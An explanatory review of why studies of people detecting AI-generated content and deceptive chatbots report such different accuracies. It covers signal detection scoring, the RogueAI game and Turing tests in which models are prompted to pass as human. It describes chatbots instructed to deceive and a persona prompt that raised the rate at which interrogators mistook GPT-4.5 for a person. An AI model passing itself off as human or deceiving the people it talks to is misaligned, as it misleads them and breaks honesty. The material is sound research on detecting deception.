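# Why human judgments of machine-generated deception vary so much between studies

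## What the studies measure and how far their results differ

Research on human detection of AI deception measures how well people can tell machine-made content from human-made content, or a deceptive AI system from an honest one. In a typical study, volunteers look at photographs, read texts, listen to voices or chat with a program, and judge each one. Some of the material consists of deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or speech that pass for recordings of real people or events. The results matter to anyone worried about fraud and disinformation, and also to AI research, because people who test AI systems for deception or persuasion often ask human raters which outputs were deceptive and score the system against those answers, treating them as ground truth. If the raters are often wrong, the scores are wrong too. Published estimates of how often raters are wrong differ enormously.

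*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human-made ones. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 raters in all, the researchers expressed no confidence that people do better than chance. In six, with 916 raters, they concluded that people can tell the difference, and in the other seven they took no clear side. Higher accuracy did not always go with a more optimistic conclusion. Accuracy was 67% in one of the 17 pessimistic studies, in which six raters judged running plans, and 61% in one of the six optimistic studies, in which 250 raters judged faces.

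The two ends of the range come from very few people. The 100% comes from Holyoak (2026), *Human versus artificial creativity*, a case study in which two expert poets compared an original poem with one that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written from the same prompt. According to Ramos, both identified the machine's poem. Two people guessing blindly would both be right one time in four, and Holyoak had recruited the poets as critics, not to estimate a detection rate. The 28% comes from 20 university language instructors. The figures in the review also do not all measure the same thing. Ramos describes the 28% as the instructors' chance of correctly identifying machine translations, which, as worded, covers only their success on the fakes. Similarly, Högemann and colleagues found that people recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images, but this does not show how often the same people mistook real photographs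 for fakes.

Ramos also computed 34 confidence intervals, using the number of raters as the sample size. Eight were entirely above 50% and one was entirely below. The other 25 included 50%, so some of the disagreement may be sampling error in small studies.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies into a weighted average, give less extreme results. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on deepfakes, with 86,155 participants in total, and found an average accuracy of 55.5%.

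| Type of deepfake | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Image | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covers only still images of faces. Average accuracy across its 36 studies, which included 51 experiments and 13,197 participants, was 56.1%.

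Diel and colleagues describe performance as consistently at chance, while Stockner and colleagues describe it as above chance. The two reviews' averages are practically the same, but their conclusions differ because the interval around Diel and colleagues' average is wide enough to include 50%.

The intervals in the table are also a reason not to rank the media. Audio has the highest estimate, but it is based on only eight effects and its interval is 45 points wide. Ramos's review is consistent with audio ranking first, since all three of its voice studies had intervals above 50%, compared with three of seven image estimates and two of 24 text estimates. But three voice studies are too few to confirm the ranking.

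An average of 55% or 56% poorly predicts the result of any new study. Stockner and colleagues found significant heterogeneity, meaning that results differed between studies by more than chance in the selection of participants would explain. Results varied with the type of deepfake, how participants gave their answers, the year of publication and the quality of the study. Accuracy rose to 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. Diel and colleagues found a similar rise, to 65.1%, with methods such as training with feedback and help from AI tools.

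### Provenance, veracity and intent

Some of the variation arises because researchers ask raters different questions. A provenance judgment concerns whether a machine or a person made an item. A veracity judgment concerns whether what the item says or shows is true. An intent judgment concerns whether the speaker or system was trying to cause a false belief.

Whether an item is machine-made, whether it is false and whether it is meant to deceive are separate questions. A chatbot's accurate summary of a news story is machine-made, true and honest. A false health claim that someone passes on in good faith is human-made and false but not meant to deceive. A salesman can deceive a customer using only true statements if he leaves out an important fact.

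In nearly all of the studies in Ramos's review, raters judge whether a person or a machine made an item. The items include fake restaurant reviews and phishing material, whose makers plausibly mean harm, but also radiology reports, exam questions and phone wallpapers, which may involve no deception. A rater who cannot tell a machine's radiology report from a doctor's has not necessarily fallen for a lie, because the report may be correct.

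In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) used a game to test how well people judge intent. The player questions two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. The player knows that both are machines, so recognizing machine-like prose doesn't help. One chatbot is told to answer truthfully and the other is allowed to deceive. After asking each at most four questions, the player must decide which to shut off. In 415 completed sessions, all in Italian, players chose correctly 56.6% of the time. The deceptive chatbot tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful replies, and a simple rule based on those traits was right in 75.6% of cases.

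The 56.6% figure is within about a percentage point of the averages for deepfakes, but a player who misses an evasive answer fails at a different task from a viewer who misses a badly rendered ear. The similar figures are not evidence that the same people would fail at both tasks, or that training in one would help with the other.

Reviews nonetheless mix the categories. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, covered 40 studies of altered video, images and audio. Several of them measured detection by asking whether a statement in the clip was true, for instance whether Barack Obama had called Donald Trump a crude name. A viewer can answer that correctly because the remark sounds out of character, without noticing anything wrong with the video. A viewer may also recognise a clip as synthetic and still believe its claim. *Intellectual Humility as a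 Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) identifies the link between spotting AI authorship and resisting misinformation as a critical gap in the literature. Until researchers fill that gap, a provenance score cannot be used to measure how easily people believe falsehoods.

Provenance and deception overlap in one setting, the Turing test, in which a person converses by text with hidden partners and tries to work out which is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) treats the test as a measure of a model's ability to deceive. This is reasonable because the model is instructed to convince people that it is human, which is a lie about provenance. An AI-written essay involves no such lie if nobody has presented it as anyone's work.

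### Scoring the answers

Studies score judgments in the same way whatever question they ask, and research on human liars provides the clearest numerical example. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Researchers had arranged for the speakers to lie or tell the truth, so a statement was false exactly when the speaker intended it to be. In a typical study, 41 raters each judged 16 short statements, usually half of them lies. On average, raters correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

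Applied to 100 lies and 100 truths, those averages give the following counts.

| | Rater answers "lie" | Rater answers "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 100 truths | 39 | 61 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct: (47 + 61) / 200, or 54%. The hit rate is the share of lies that raters flag, 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that they wrongly flag, 39%. For any study,

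accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

where p is the base rate, the share of items that really are lies or fakes. When p is one half, accuracy is the plain average of the success rates on the two kinds of item. At other values of p the same raters can earn a quite different accuracy.

Raters said "lie" to 47% of the lies (the hit rate) and 39% of the truths. The hit rate should be compared with that 39% rather than with 50%, and the 8-point difference is the evidence that raters could partly tell lies from truths. They also answered "honest" 114 times out of 200, or 57%, although only half the statements were honest. A tendency to favor one answer whatever the item is called response bias, and a tendency to favor "honest" or "real" is called truth bias.

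Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates the lean from the ability. It supposes that each statement leaves the rater with an impression of dishonesty, stronger for some statements than for others. The impressions from lies and from truths form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for lies a little further along. The rater sets a threshold and says "lie" to anything beyond it. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

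d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.50) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative values. Here z(0.47) is −0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279, so d′ is 0.20. A d′ of zero would mean no discrimination. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups of raters and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. These are slightly higher than 0.20 because they averaged at a different stage and did not round first.

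The position of the threshold has its own index, usually written c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For these data c is 0.18. Zero means no lean, and a positive value means a reluctance to say "lie".

Holding d′ at 0.20 and moving only the threshold shows what response bias can do to each figure when half the items are lies.

| Raters' lean | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
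|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards "lie" | −1.00 | 86% | 82% | 52% |
| None | 0 | 54% | 46% | 54% |
| As in Bond and DePaulo | 0.18 | 47% | 39% | 54% |
| Strongly towards "honest" | 1.00 | 18% | 14% | 52% |

The raters in all four rows are equally able to tell lies from truths, and their accuracy barely changes, but their hit rate ranges from 18% to 86%. A researcher who reported only the hit rate could conclude that people catch most lies or few of them, depending on how suspicious the raters were.

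In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, groups of raters that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), and each of the two success rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Bond and DePaulo attribute the differences between studies largely to raters' threshold for calling a statement a lie, and much less to their ability to tell lies from truths. Overall accuracy varied much less. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but with sampling error removed, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 points.

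In the research on human lies, 343 of the 384 groups of raters judged equal numbers of lies and truths. Under those conditions, the studies ranked almost identically on accuracy and d′, with a correlation of 0.988. Percentage correct therefore works well enough for balanced studies, but not when studies differ in their share of fakes, and it never shows which kind of error the raters made. *Is this real?*, a study of deepfake videos, reports discrimination and decision bias separately. It found that people's discrimination between real and fake videos was "rather good" and that they showed less bias than one of the detection algorithms.

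### Results below 50%

An accuracy below one half can mean several things, not just that people judge worse than they would by guessing, and the formulas help to distinguish them.

In a balanced study, response bias alone cannot explain accuracy reliably below 50%. If raters cannot tell fakes from genuine items, their hit rate equals their false-alarm rate, and their accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and (1 − false-alarm rate), is 50% however strongly they lean towards one answer. To score reliably lower, they must flag genuine items more often than fakes, which makes d′ negative. This means they have noticed a difference between the two but applied the labels the wrong way round.

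In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), non-expert readers made 16,340 judgments about whether poems were written by AI or by humans, and 46.6% were correct. With equal numbers of each kind of poem, that accuracy means readers labeled human poems as AI-generated about 7 percentage points more often than they did AI poems. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference across so many judgments. "Indistinguishable" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because readers who perceived no difference would have scored 50%.

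Alkhofi (2025), in *Man vs. machine*, found what may be the same reversal, and the study's design suggests how it arises. Twenty-two university instructors compared 22 student translations from English into Arabic with Google Translate's versions of the same sentences. They rated quality from 1 to 5 and then said which version seemed machine-generated. The machine's translations averaged 3.73 and the students' 2.77, so the instructors clearly responded to a difference between the two kinds. But they often credited the better translation to the student, because they judged quality well but held an outdated belief that students translate better than machines. The 28% at the bottom of Ramos's range comes from a separate paper by Alkhofi on the same kind of instructors, so a similar mistake probably explains that result too, though this has not been established.

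In the Turing test by Jones and Bergen, each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted, slang-using young person, interrogators chose it as the human in 73% of games, so their accuracy was 27%. A general tendency to believe that everyone is human cannot explain this, because the interrogators had to name exactly one of the two. The same interrogators picked the human in 77% of games against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, so they were not simply bad at the task.

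Comparing two items at once also changes the arithmetic. A rater who sees both has more to go on than a rater who sees one, so the same percentage reflects less ability. For a choice between two items, and leaving aside any preference for the left or right position,

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

which gives −0.87 for the GPT-4.5 games. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of 0.74 when raters choose between a pair, and to 1.05 when unbiased raters judge items one at a time. Studies that use the two formats can therefore report the same percentage for rather different levels of skill.

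Other results below 50% have more ordinary causes. One is truth bias in a study where most items are fakes. If four items in five are fake, raters with no ability who answer "real" 70% of the time will be correct on only 38% of all items. If the published figure is a hit rate, meaning the share of fakes correctly identified, the same bias produces a low number whatever the proportion of fakes. The choice of items can also produce a low result. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' study recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev, so using that generator alone would have cut the headline figure by more than half.

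### How the choice of index changes the verdict

Bond and DePaulo's abstract reports the average discrimination of lies from truths as "a mean accuracy d of roughly .40", twice the d′ of 0.20 worked out above. Despite their similar names, d and d′ are different indexes. For yes-or-no judgments, d is the difference between the share of truths judged honest (61%) and the share of lies judged honest (53%), divided by a standard deviation, where possible that of those shares across raters. A difference of 8 points and a standard deviation of 20 points give a d of 0.40.

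This d depends on how consistent the raters are with one another, and therefore on how many items each rater judged. Suppose all raters have the same ability. If each judges eight lies and eight truths, their individual percentages will vary by about 17 points through chance alone, and d will be 0.46. If each judges 32 lies and 32 truths, the variation falls to about 9 points and d doubles to 0.92, even though the raters are no better at detecting lies.

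The choice of index matters because an effect of 0.40 sounds respectable, and Bond and DePaulo place it above the 60th percentile of effects in social psychology. Earlier reviews found values of 0.86 to 1.14, which suggested that people are very good at detecting lies, while reviews of percentage correct found about 57% and concluded that people are inaccurate. Both descriptions can be true of the same data because people on average do only slightly better than chance, but consistently enough for the difference to be noticeable relative to the variation between raters. The 54% accuracy figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how often a rater will be wrong about an individual statement.

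Deepfake studies use an even wider range of measures. Somoray and colleagues found that when researchers asked participants directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. When researchers asked indirectly, for example whether participants had noticed anything in a video, they counted a detection only if someone mentioned manipulation. Those detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%. They are hit rates among people who did not know the task was to spot fakes, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracy figures.

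Other scores in the same review are easy to misread. In one study, 6 of 20 participants (30%) identified every video correctly. Accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, can be much higher than the share of participants with perfect scores. For example, raters who get each item right 80% of the time will get five out of five only 33% of the time. Groh and colleagues scored correct answers by the participant's confidence, so a participant who correctly called an item fake with 82% confidence earned 0.82. Under that rule, hesitant raters score lower even if all their answers are correct.

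Another measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious to raters than a randomly chosen real item. Somoray and colleagues cite one human AUC of 0.8747 as "87.47%", which could be mistaken for an accuracy score. Under the bell-curve model above, it corresponds to about 79% correct for an unbiased rater who judges equal numbers of real and fake items one at a time.

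The hardest figure to interpret comes from Diel and colleagues, who report an odds ratio of 0.64 (interval 0.52 to 0.79) alongside the 55.5% accuracy. They take the odds ratio to mean that participants have a 39% chance of detecting deepfakes, "which is worse than chance". An accuracy of 55.5% is better than chance, and the discrepancy probably comes from the conversion from one scale to another.

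Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Odds of 0.64 correspond to a probability of 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%. But an odds ratio is one odds divided by another, and it converts to a probability in this way only if the second odds are 1. For example, Bond and DePaulo report odds of 1.65 for classifying a truth correctly and 0.91 for a lie, which convert to 62% and 48%. They also report an odds ratio of 1.46, which is the odds that raters judge a truth to be honest divided by the odds that they judge a lie to be honest. Converting 1.46 in the same way gives 59%, which is not the rate of anything in the data.

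Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64, but their abstract does not define the two odds being compared. Three definitions are plausible, and each has different implications if half the items were fake and the 55.5% accuracy came from the same studies.

| What 0.64 might compare | What it would imply | Does the 39% follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of flagging a fake, against even odds | 39% correct on fakes, 72% on real items | Yes, as a hit rate |
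| Odds of a correct answer on fakes, against the odds on real items | 50% correct on fakes, 61% on real items | No |
| Odds of answering "fake" to a fake, against the odds of answering "fake" to a real item | Accuracy below 50%, contradicting the 55.5% | No |

The middle definition is consistent with Stockner and colleagues' finding that accuracy was higher on real faces than on deepfakes, but this does not establish which definition Diel and colleagues used. None of the three definitions justifies reading the 39% as "worse than chance" when accuracy was 55.5%. Even if the 39% is a hit rate, the raters would have flagged only 28% of the real items, and flagging fakes more often than real items is better than chance. The pooled accuracy, with its interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, is the safer number to quote from Diel and colleagues' review.

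## Deciding what raters are asked, told and allowed to do

Two research teams can show the same fakes to the same kind of raters and still publish very different figures, because each team decides which question to ask, how raters answer it, whether they know that some items are fake, whether they can question the speaker, and how long they have.

### The question

The most direct way to see how a question affects judgments is to ask the same person two questions about the same item. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had participants read short news texts and set one slider for source, from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and another for authenticity, from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". People had written some of the texts and six language models had written the others, and both groups included real and fake stories. The two sliders let a reader who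 takes a text for a machine's accurate paraphrase of a true story mark it as both machine-made and legitimate, whereas a single "real or fake?" question would leave that reader with no right answer.

Ratings of machine-made and human-made texts overlapped almost completely on both sliders. The average source ratings were 0.04 standard deviations apart, and readers found the mach
s' texts about as legitimate as the people's. Loth and colleagues report authenticity ratings by whether a person or a machine wrote the story, not by whether the story was true, so we can't tell from these ratings whether readers could distinguish true stories from false ones. They also don't report whether the readers who did well on one question did well on the other, although their design would have let them check.

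The null result on source is also weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the texts were machine-made. If the 2,318 judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of them concerned human texts, and the 95% interval around the difference would run from roughly −0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. The upper end corresponds to 57% correct for an unbiased reader, slightly above the averages in the two deepfake meta-analyses. The published counts also conflict, since 1,054 participants with at least five texts each would make at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

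The question also steers raters towards some kinds of evidence and away from others. In RogueAI, a game in which the player has to find the deceptive one of two chatbots, Candussio and colleagues gave players a fictional case and a culprit to unmask. In 43% of sessions the player acted like a detective and asked about a detail of the case, such as a timestamp or an access log. Those players were right 52.8% of the time, against 59.5% for the rest. Both chatbots had the same facts, so asking about them may not have helped players tell the two apart. The chatbots did differ in manner, as the deceptive one put questions back to the player three times as often as the truthful one and hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17%.

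A rule built on these surface traits identified the deceiver in 75.6% of the 415 completed sessions, against 56.6% for the players. Candussio and colleagues treat this 19-point gap as their central finding and conclude that players failed to use an available signal. But the rule had an advantage over new players, who started with no solved cases to learn from. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted differences between the two chatbots in word count, hedging, question marks and ellipses. (It does not include helpfulness, on which the chatbots also differed.) Candussio and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the sessions, using the correct answers, then tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every fifth had served as the test, so the formula learned from about 330 solved cases each time.

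A much cruder rule, picking the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time, only four percentage points better than the players. Even this rule relies on hindsight, because nobody had told the players that the liar would use fewer words, and they could just as reasonably have suspected the chatbot that explained too much.

The gap shows that the transcripts contained enough information to identify the deceiver about three times in four, so the players' low score does not mean that the deception was undetectable. But the gap is poor evidence that the players were careless. The signs of deception may also be specific to this game, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both parts, in Italian, in three scenarios. A different model might deceive by being long-winded and helpful.

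The deceptive chatbot was allowed to lie but didn't have to, and Candussio and colleagues scored players' answers by its role, whether or not it had lied. If it told the truth throughout a session, a player who found no lie would have judged the conversation correctly but could still have lost the game.

### The answer format

Raters of the same ability will earn different percentages in different formats. Suppose that d′ is 1, so that the average fake looks one standard deviation more suspicious than the average genuine item. An unbiased rater who judges items one at a time puts the threshold halfway between the peaks, half a standard deviation from each, and is right 69% of the time. In general,

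accuracy on single items = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion.

A rater who sees a fake and a genuine item together has an easier job and only needs to pick the more suspicious one. The difference between the two impressions averages 1, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41) because both impressions vary randomly. The rater is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens 76% of the time. The same model gives results for larger sets.

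| Task for raters with a d′ of 1 | Result from guessing | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge single items, half of them fake | 50% | 69% |
| Pick the fake from a pair | 50% | 76% |
| Pick the only fake from a set of five | 20% | 49% |
| Sort five items into fake and genuine without a mistake | 3% | 16% |

When raters see a set of five items with one fake, the model assumes that they choose the most suspicious item. For the sorting task, it assumes that raters judge each item separately with an unbiased threshold, and that guessers choose either label with equal probability.

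Because RogueAI players chose between two chatbots, their 56.6% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, which would give 55% accuracy on single items. Bond and DePaulo's raters, who judged human speakers mostly one at a time, averaged 54% and also had a mean d′ of 0.24. The chatbots therefore look slightly easier to catch than human liars when the raw percentages are compared, but not when the d′ values are.

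The chance level is not always obvious. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 365 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Four were genuine and one was a deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. The researchers first explained what deepfakes are and said that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. After the viewing, they asked which clips were fake, and counted an answer as correct only if the participant selected the deepfake alone. Only 21.6% of participants answered correctly.

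For Lewis and colleagues' figure of 21.6%, 11% is a better benchmark than 20%, which makes the result look like guesswork. The 20% benchmark assumes that everyone picks one clip out of five, but participants could select as many as they liked, and 45% selected more than one. Lewis and colleagues scored all of these participants as wrong, including any who had spotted the deepfake and wrongly added a genuine clip. If the other 55% had picked at random, a fifth of them would have been right, or 11% of the whole sample.

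Among the participants who selected a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing. If they chose the clip they found most suspicious of the five, their d′ was about 0.7, which would give about 63% correct when judging clips one at a time. That is fairly good for this literature, but it comes from one deepfake, always in fourth place, and only from participants who were willing to choose a single clip.

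Lewis and colleagues calculate that a viewer who classifies 65% of single videos correctly will get five in a row right only 12% of the time. Requiring a perfect set makes moderately able viewers appear unable to spot fakes. If the researchers had told participants that exactly one clip was fake and asked them to pick it, the chance level would have been 20% for everyone.

Sliders bring a different problem, because the midpoint of a scale is not a chance level. Loth and colleagues converted their source ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and described the averages for the six language models, which lay between 0.44 and 0.55, as clustering around chance. But machine texts could average 0.5 because readers left every slider in the middle, or because readers were certain every time and wrong half the time. Even very skilled readers could give machine texts that average, if they gave human texts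 an average of 0.9. Researchers can tell whether readers distinguished the two kinds of text only by comparing the ratings of each.

### The warning

Raters in a detection study usually know that some of the items are fake. Someone scrolling through videos or chatting with a stranger has not been warned, and this may make a large difference. The most striking figures come from an experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026), one of the 30 studies in Ramos's review, in which 21 women held text conversations with a chatbot or a human experimenter. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time when they did not.

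A gap of 33 points would be among the largest effects of any design choice, but a sample of 21 people is too small to estimate it precisely. If each figure is based on all 21 women, the 95% intervals are 65% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 71% without it. The intervals would be wider if each condition included only some of the women. The sample also can't show whether men would respond similarly, and experimenters may not chat as strangers do.

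The reason for the gap is also uncertain. Women who knew that their partner might be a machine could test it during the conversation, while those who did not know presumably had to think back over a chat that they had taken at face value. Response bias could also contribute. If half the partners were chatbots and every unwarned participant assumed that hers was human, accuracy would be 50%, close to the 52% observed. Separate success rates for chatbots and humans would show whether participants failed to notice the chatbots or were reluctant to call a partner a machine.

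Lewis and colleagues ran a larger test without a warning. They showed 354 people the same five Cruise clips, including the deepfake, and 361 others five genuine clips, then asked everyone whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% in the group that saw only genuine clips. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about −0.03, effectively zero. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +6 percentage points, so a few viewers may have noticed the deepfake, but not many.

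Most of the oddities people reported had nothing to do with the deepfake. Both groups most often named the second clip, which was genuine. The group that saw the deepfake named it next most often. Lewis and colleagues take this as a hint that people who had noticed something were slightly better at detecting the deepfake than if they had guessed.

The 32.9% and the 21.6% from the warned group measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the warning made people worse. The researchers asked the unwarned viewers about anything unusual, but asked the warned viewers about deepfakes. They also counted any report of an oddity in the unwarned group, but only a perfect answer in the warned one. To isolate the effect of a warning, a study has to ask both groups the same question at the end and score their answers the same way.

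A warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting fakes. Since only one clip was fake, the 45% of warned viewers who selected several clips must have included at least one genuine clip in their selection. Prior knowledge had a similar effect on unwarned viewers. Those who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were not clearly better at noticing an actual deepfake.

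Researchers can leave raters unwarned about fakes to estimate how many people a fake would fool in ordinary use, or warn them to find out how well people can spot fakes when looking for them. Unwarned tests are harder to run because they need a cover story. In *A truly human interface* (2015), the researchers told 41 adults that the study was about how strangers talk when they first meet, and that they would have a ten-minute conversation with another participant. The researchers never mentioned chatbots or AI, but a chatbot chose the partner's words, which appeared on a screen or were spoken by a woman trained to repeat them.

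This kind of cover story works only once per participant. After a researcher asks whether the partner was a machine, the participant knows what the study is about, so any later judgments count as warned. An unwarned design therefore yields about one usable judgment per person, while a warned design can yield dozens.

### The chance to interact

Raters who read a finished conversation can't test a suspicion by asking their own questions, so they depend on what someone else asked. In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* (2023), 27 people read 16 chats while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In half of the chats, one speaker was Google's chatbot Meena. On average, readers judged 4.7 of the eight human speakers and 4.7 of the eight chatbot speakers to be human. They leaned towards "human" but did not discriminate between the two. The volunteers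 who had chatted with Meena had no instructions about what to discuss, so they may never have asked anything that would have exposed it.

The Turing test gives the rater that opportunity. In the five-minute version by Jones and Bergen, the interrogators also knew that one partner was a human and the other an AI, as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They could ask whatever they liked, and they still judged GPT-4.5, in its slang-using persona, to be the human in 73% of games.

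The journal version of the work, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), shows how much of this was due to the model and how much to its instructions. Every language model received a basic prompt, which explained that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included some recent news and the rules that human participants saw. The persona prompt added the character. The researchers tested 126 undergraduates at their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

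| AI system | Persona prompt | Accuracy of undergraduates | Accuracy of Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 55% | 35% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | No | 83% | 75% |
| ELIZA | No | 82% | 73% |

A few lines instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona reduced accuracy against it by 41 points among undergraduates and 34 points among Prolific participants. Across both groups, d′ fell from about 0.5 to −0.87. Without the persona, the language models were not consistently more convincing than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

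In an exploratory study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models, then kept the most successful persona and the two models that did best. Their results therefore estimate what a well-prepared deceiver can achieve, which is relevant to fraud but not to how human these models seem by default. The human partners had no comparable coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

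Interrogators could only compare each partner with their own expectations of how people and machines behave, and those expectations were sometimes out of date. Some took ELIZA for a person because they did not think an AI would be so rude. A model that fits interrogators' expectations of a human better than the actual human does will win more than half of its games, so their accuracy can fall well below 50%.

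Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests with the opposite result, in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Newer models or better prompts could explain the difference, but comparing separate experiments cannot show how much each contributed. The prompt clearly matters, since GPT-4o without a persona fooled few interrogators in Jones and Bergen's own test. Before that test appeared, critics had objected that none of the reported passes faithfully followed Alan Turing's original instructions. Turing suggested five minutes of questioning but did not specify who the interrogators should be, how much they should know or what they should stand to gain.

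The number of partners also matters. In an earlier two-party test, interrogators spoke to a single partner and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. This is close to GPT-4.5's 73% but harder to interpret, because without a forced choice, truth bias alone can produce a high rate for any system.

Letting raters ask questions helps little if they ask the wrong ones. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to override a model's instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. These are correlations, and the people who thought of jailbreaks may have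 been better interrogators anyway.

RogueAI players had similar trouble. In 65% of sessions they asked both chatbots much the same questions, but this made no clear difference to their accuracy. In 37% they accused a chatbot outright, and they were right in 50.6% of those sessions compared with 60.2% of the others. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly.

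Research on human liars suggests that skilled questioning can make deception much easier to detect. The psychologist Timothy Levine distinguishes between watching a speaker for signs of nerves, which is all that raters can do in most lie-detection studies, and asking for information that a liar will struggle to supply. In experiments by Levine and colleagues on cheating in a trivia game, expert interviewers were right more than 95% of the time. Students who only watched recordings of expert interviews also did far better than the usual 54%, so much of the benefit came from the information the questions drew out. Raters who only read transcripts of an AI may therefore do well if a skilled person asked the questions. It is less clear which questions would work, because Levine's interviewers knew the circumstances in which people could have cheated and could press them to confess, whereas a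 chatbot with a consistent false story may offer nothing to check.

### Time and feedback

Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had a median of only eight messages per conversation. To see whether interrogators had run out of time, the researchers repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked the human in 41% of games against GPT-5, 44% against LLaMa-3.1 and 83% against ELIZA. Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier result did not depend on time pressure.

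The extra time may have helped a little. Comparing GPT-5's result with GPT-4.5's cannot isolate the effect of time, because both the model and the time limit changed, but LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA appeared in both versions. Among Prolific participants, accuracy rose from 35% to 44% against LLaMa-3.1 with its persona, and from 73% to 83% against ELIZA. Each rise is small enough to be due to chance, though accuracy improved against both systems. At best, tripling the time limit brought interrogators facing LLaMa-3.1 closer to 50% accuracy, and they still could not reliably identify the human.

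Comparing long and short conversations within one study is less informative when raters decide when to stop. In the five-minute games, interrogators could give a verdict early. Accuracy was higher in longer games against LLaMa-3.1 but lower in longer games against ELIZA. Interrogators who recognized ELIZA as a machine after three messages could stop there, leaving the confused ones in the longer games, so the result probably does not mean that talking to ELIZA longer makes it more convincing. RogueAI players could also stop early, and only 39% used all eight questions. Those who did were right 56.4% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Giving everyone the same length, as in the 15-minute test, avoids the problem, and randomly assigning raters to different lengths would measure the effect of time properly.

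Feedback can also change what a study measures. RogueAI players learned the answer right after giving their verdict, and they could review the conversation and play again with the roles reassigned. This is a good way to teach people what deception looks like, but a player's fifth game would not measure the same thing as the first. It may also reveal how many of the items are fake, and raters can then score higher by favouring the more common answer, without getting better at recognising fakes. Jones and Bergen leave open whether practice with feedback or rewards for accuracy would help interrogators. Researchers who want to know how untrained people perform should withhold the answers until after the last judgment.

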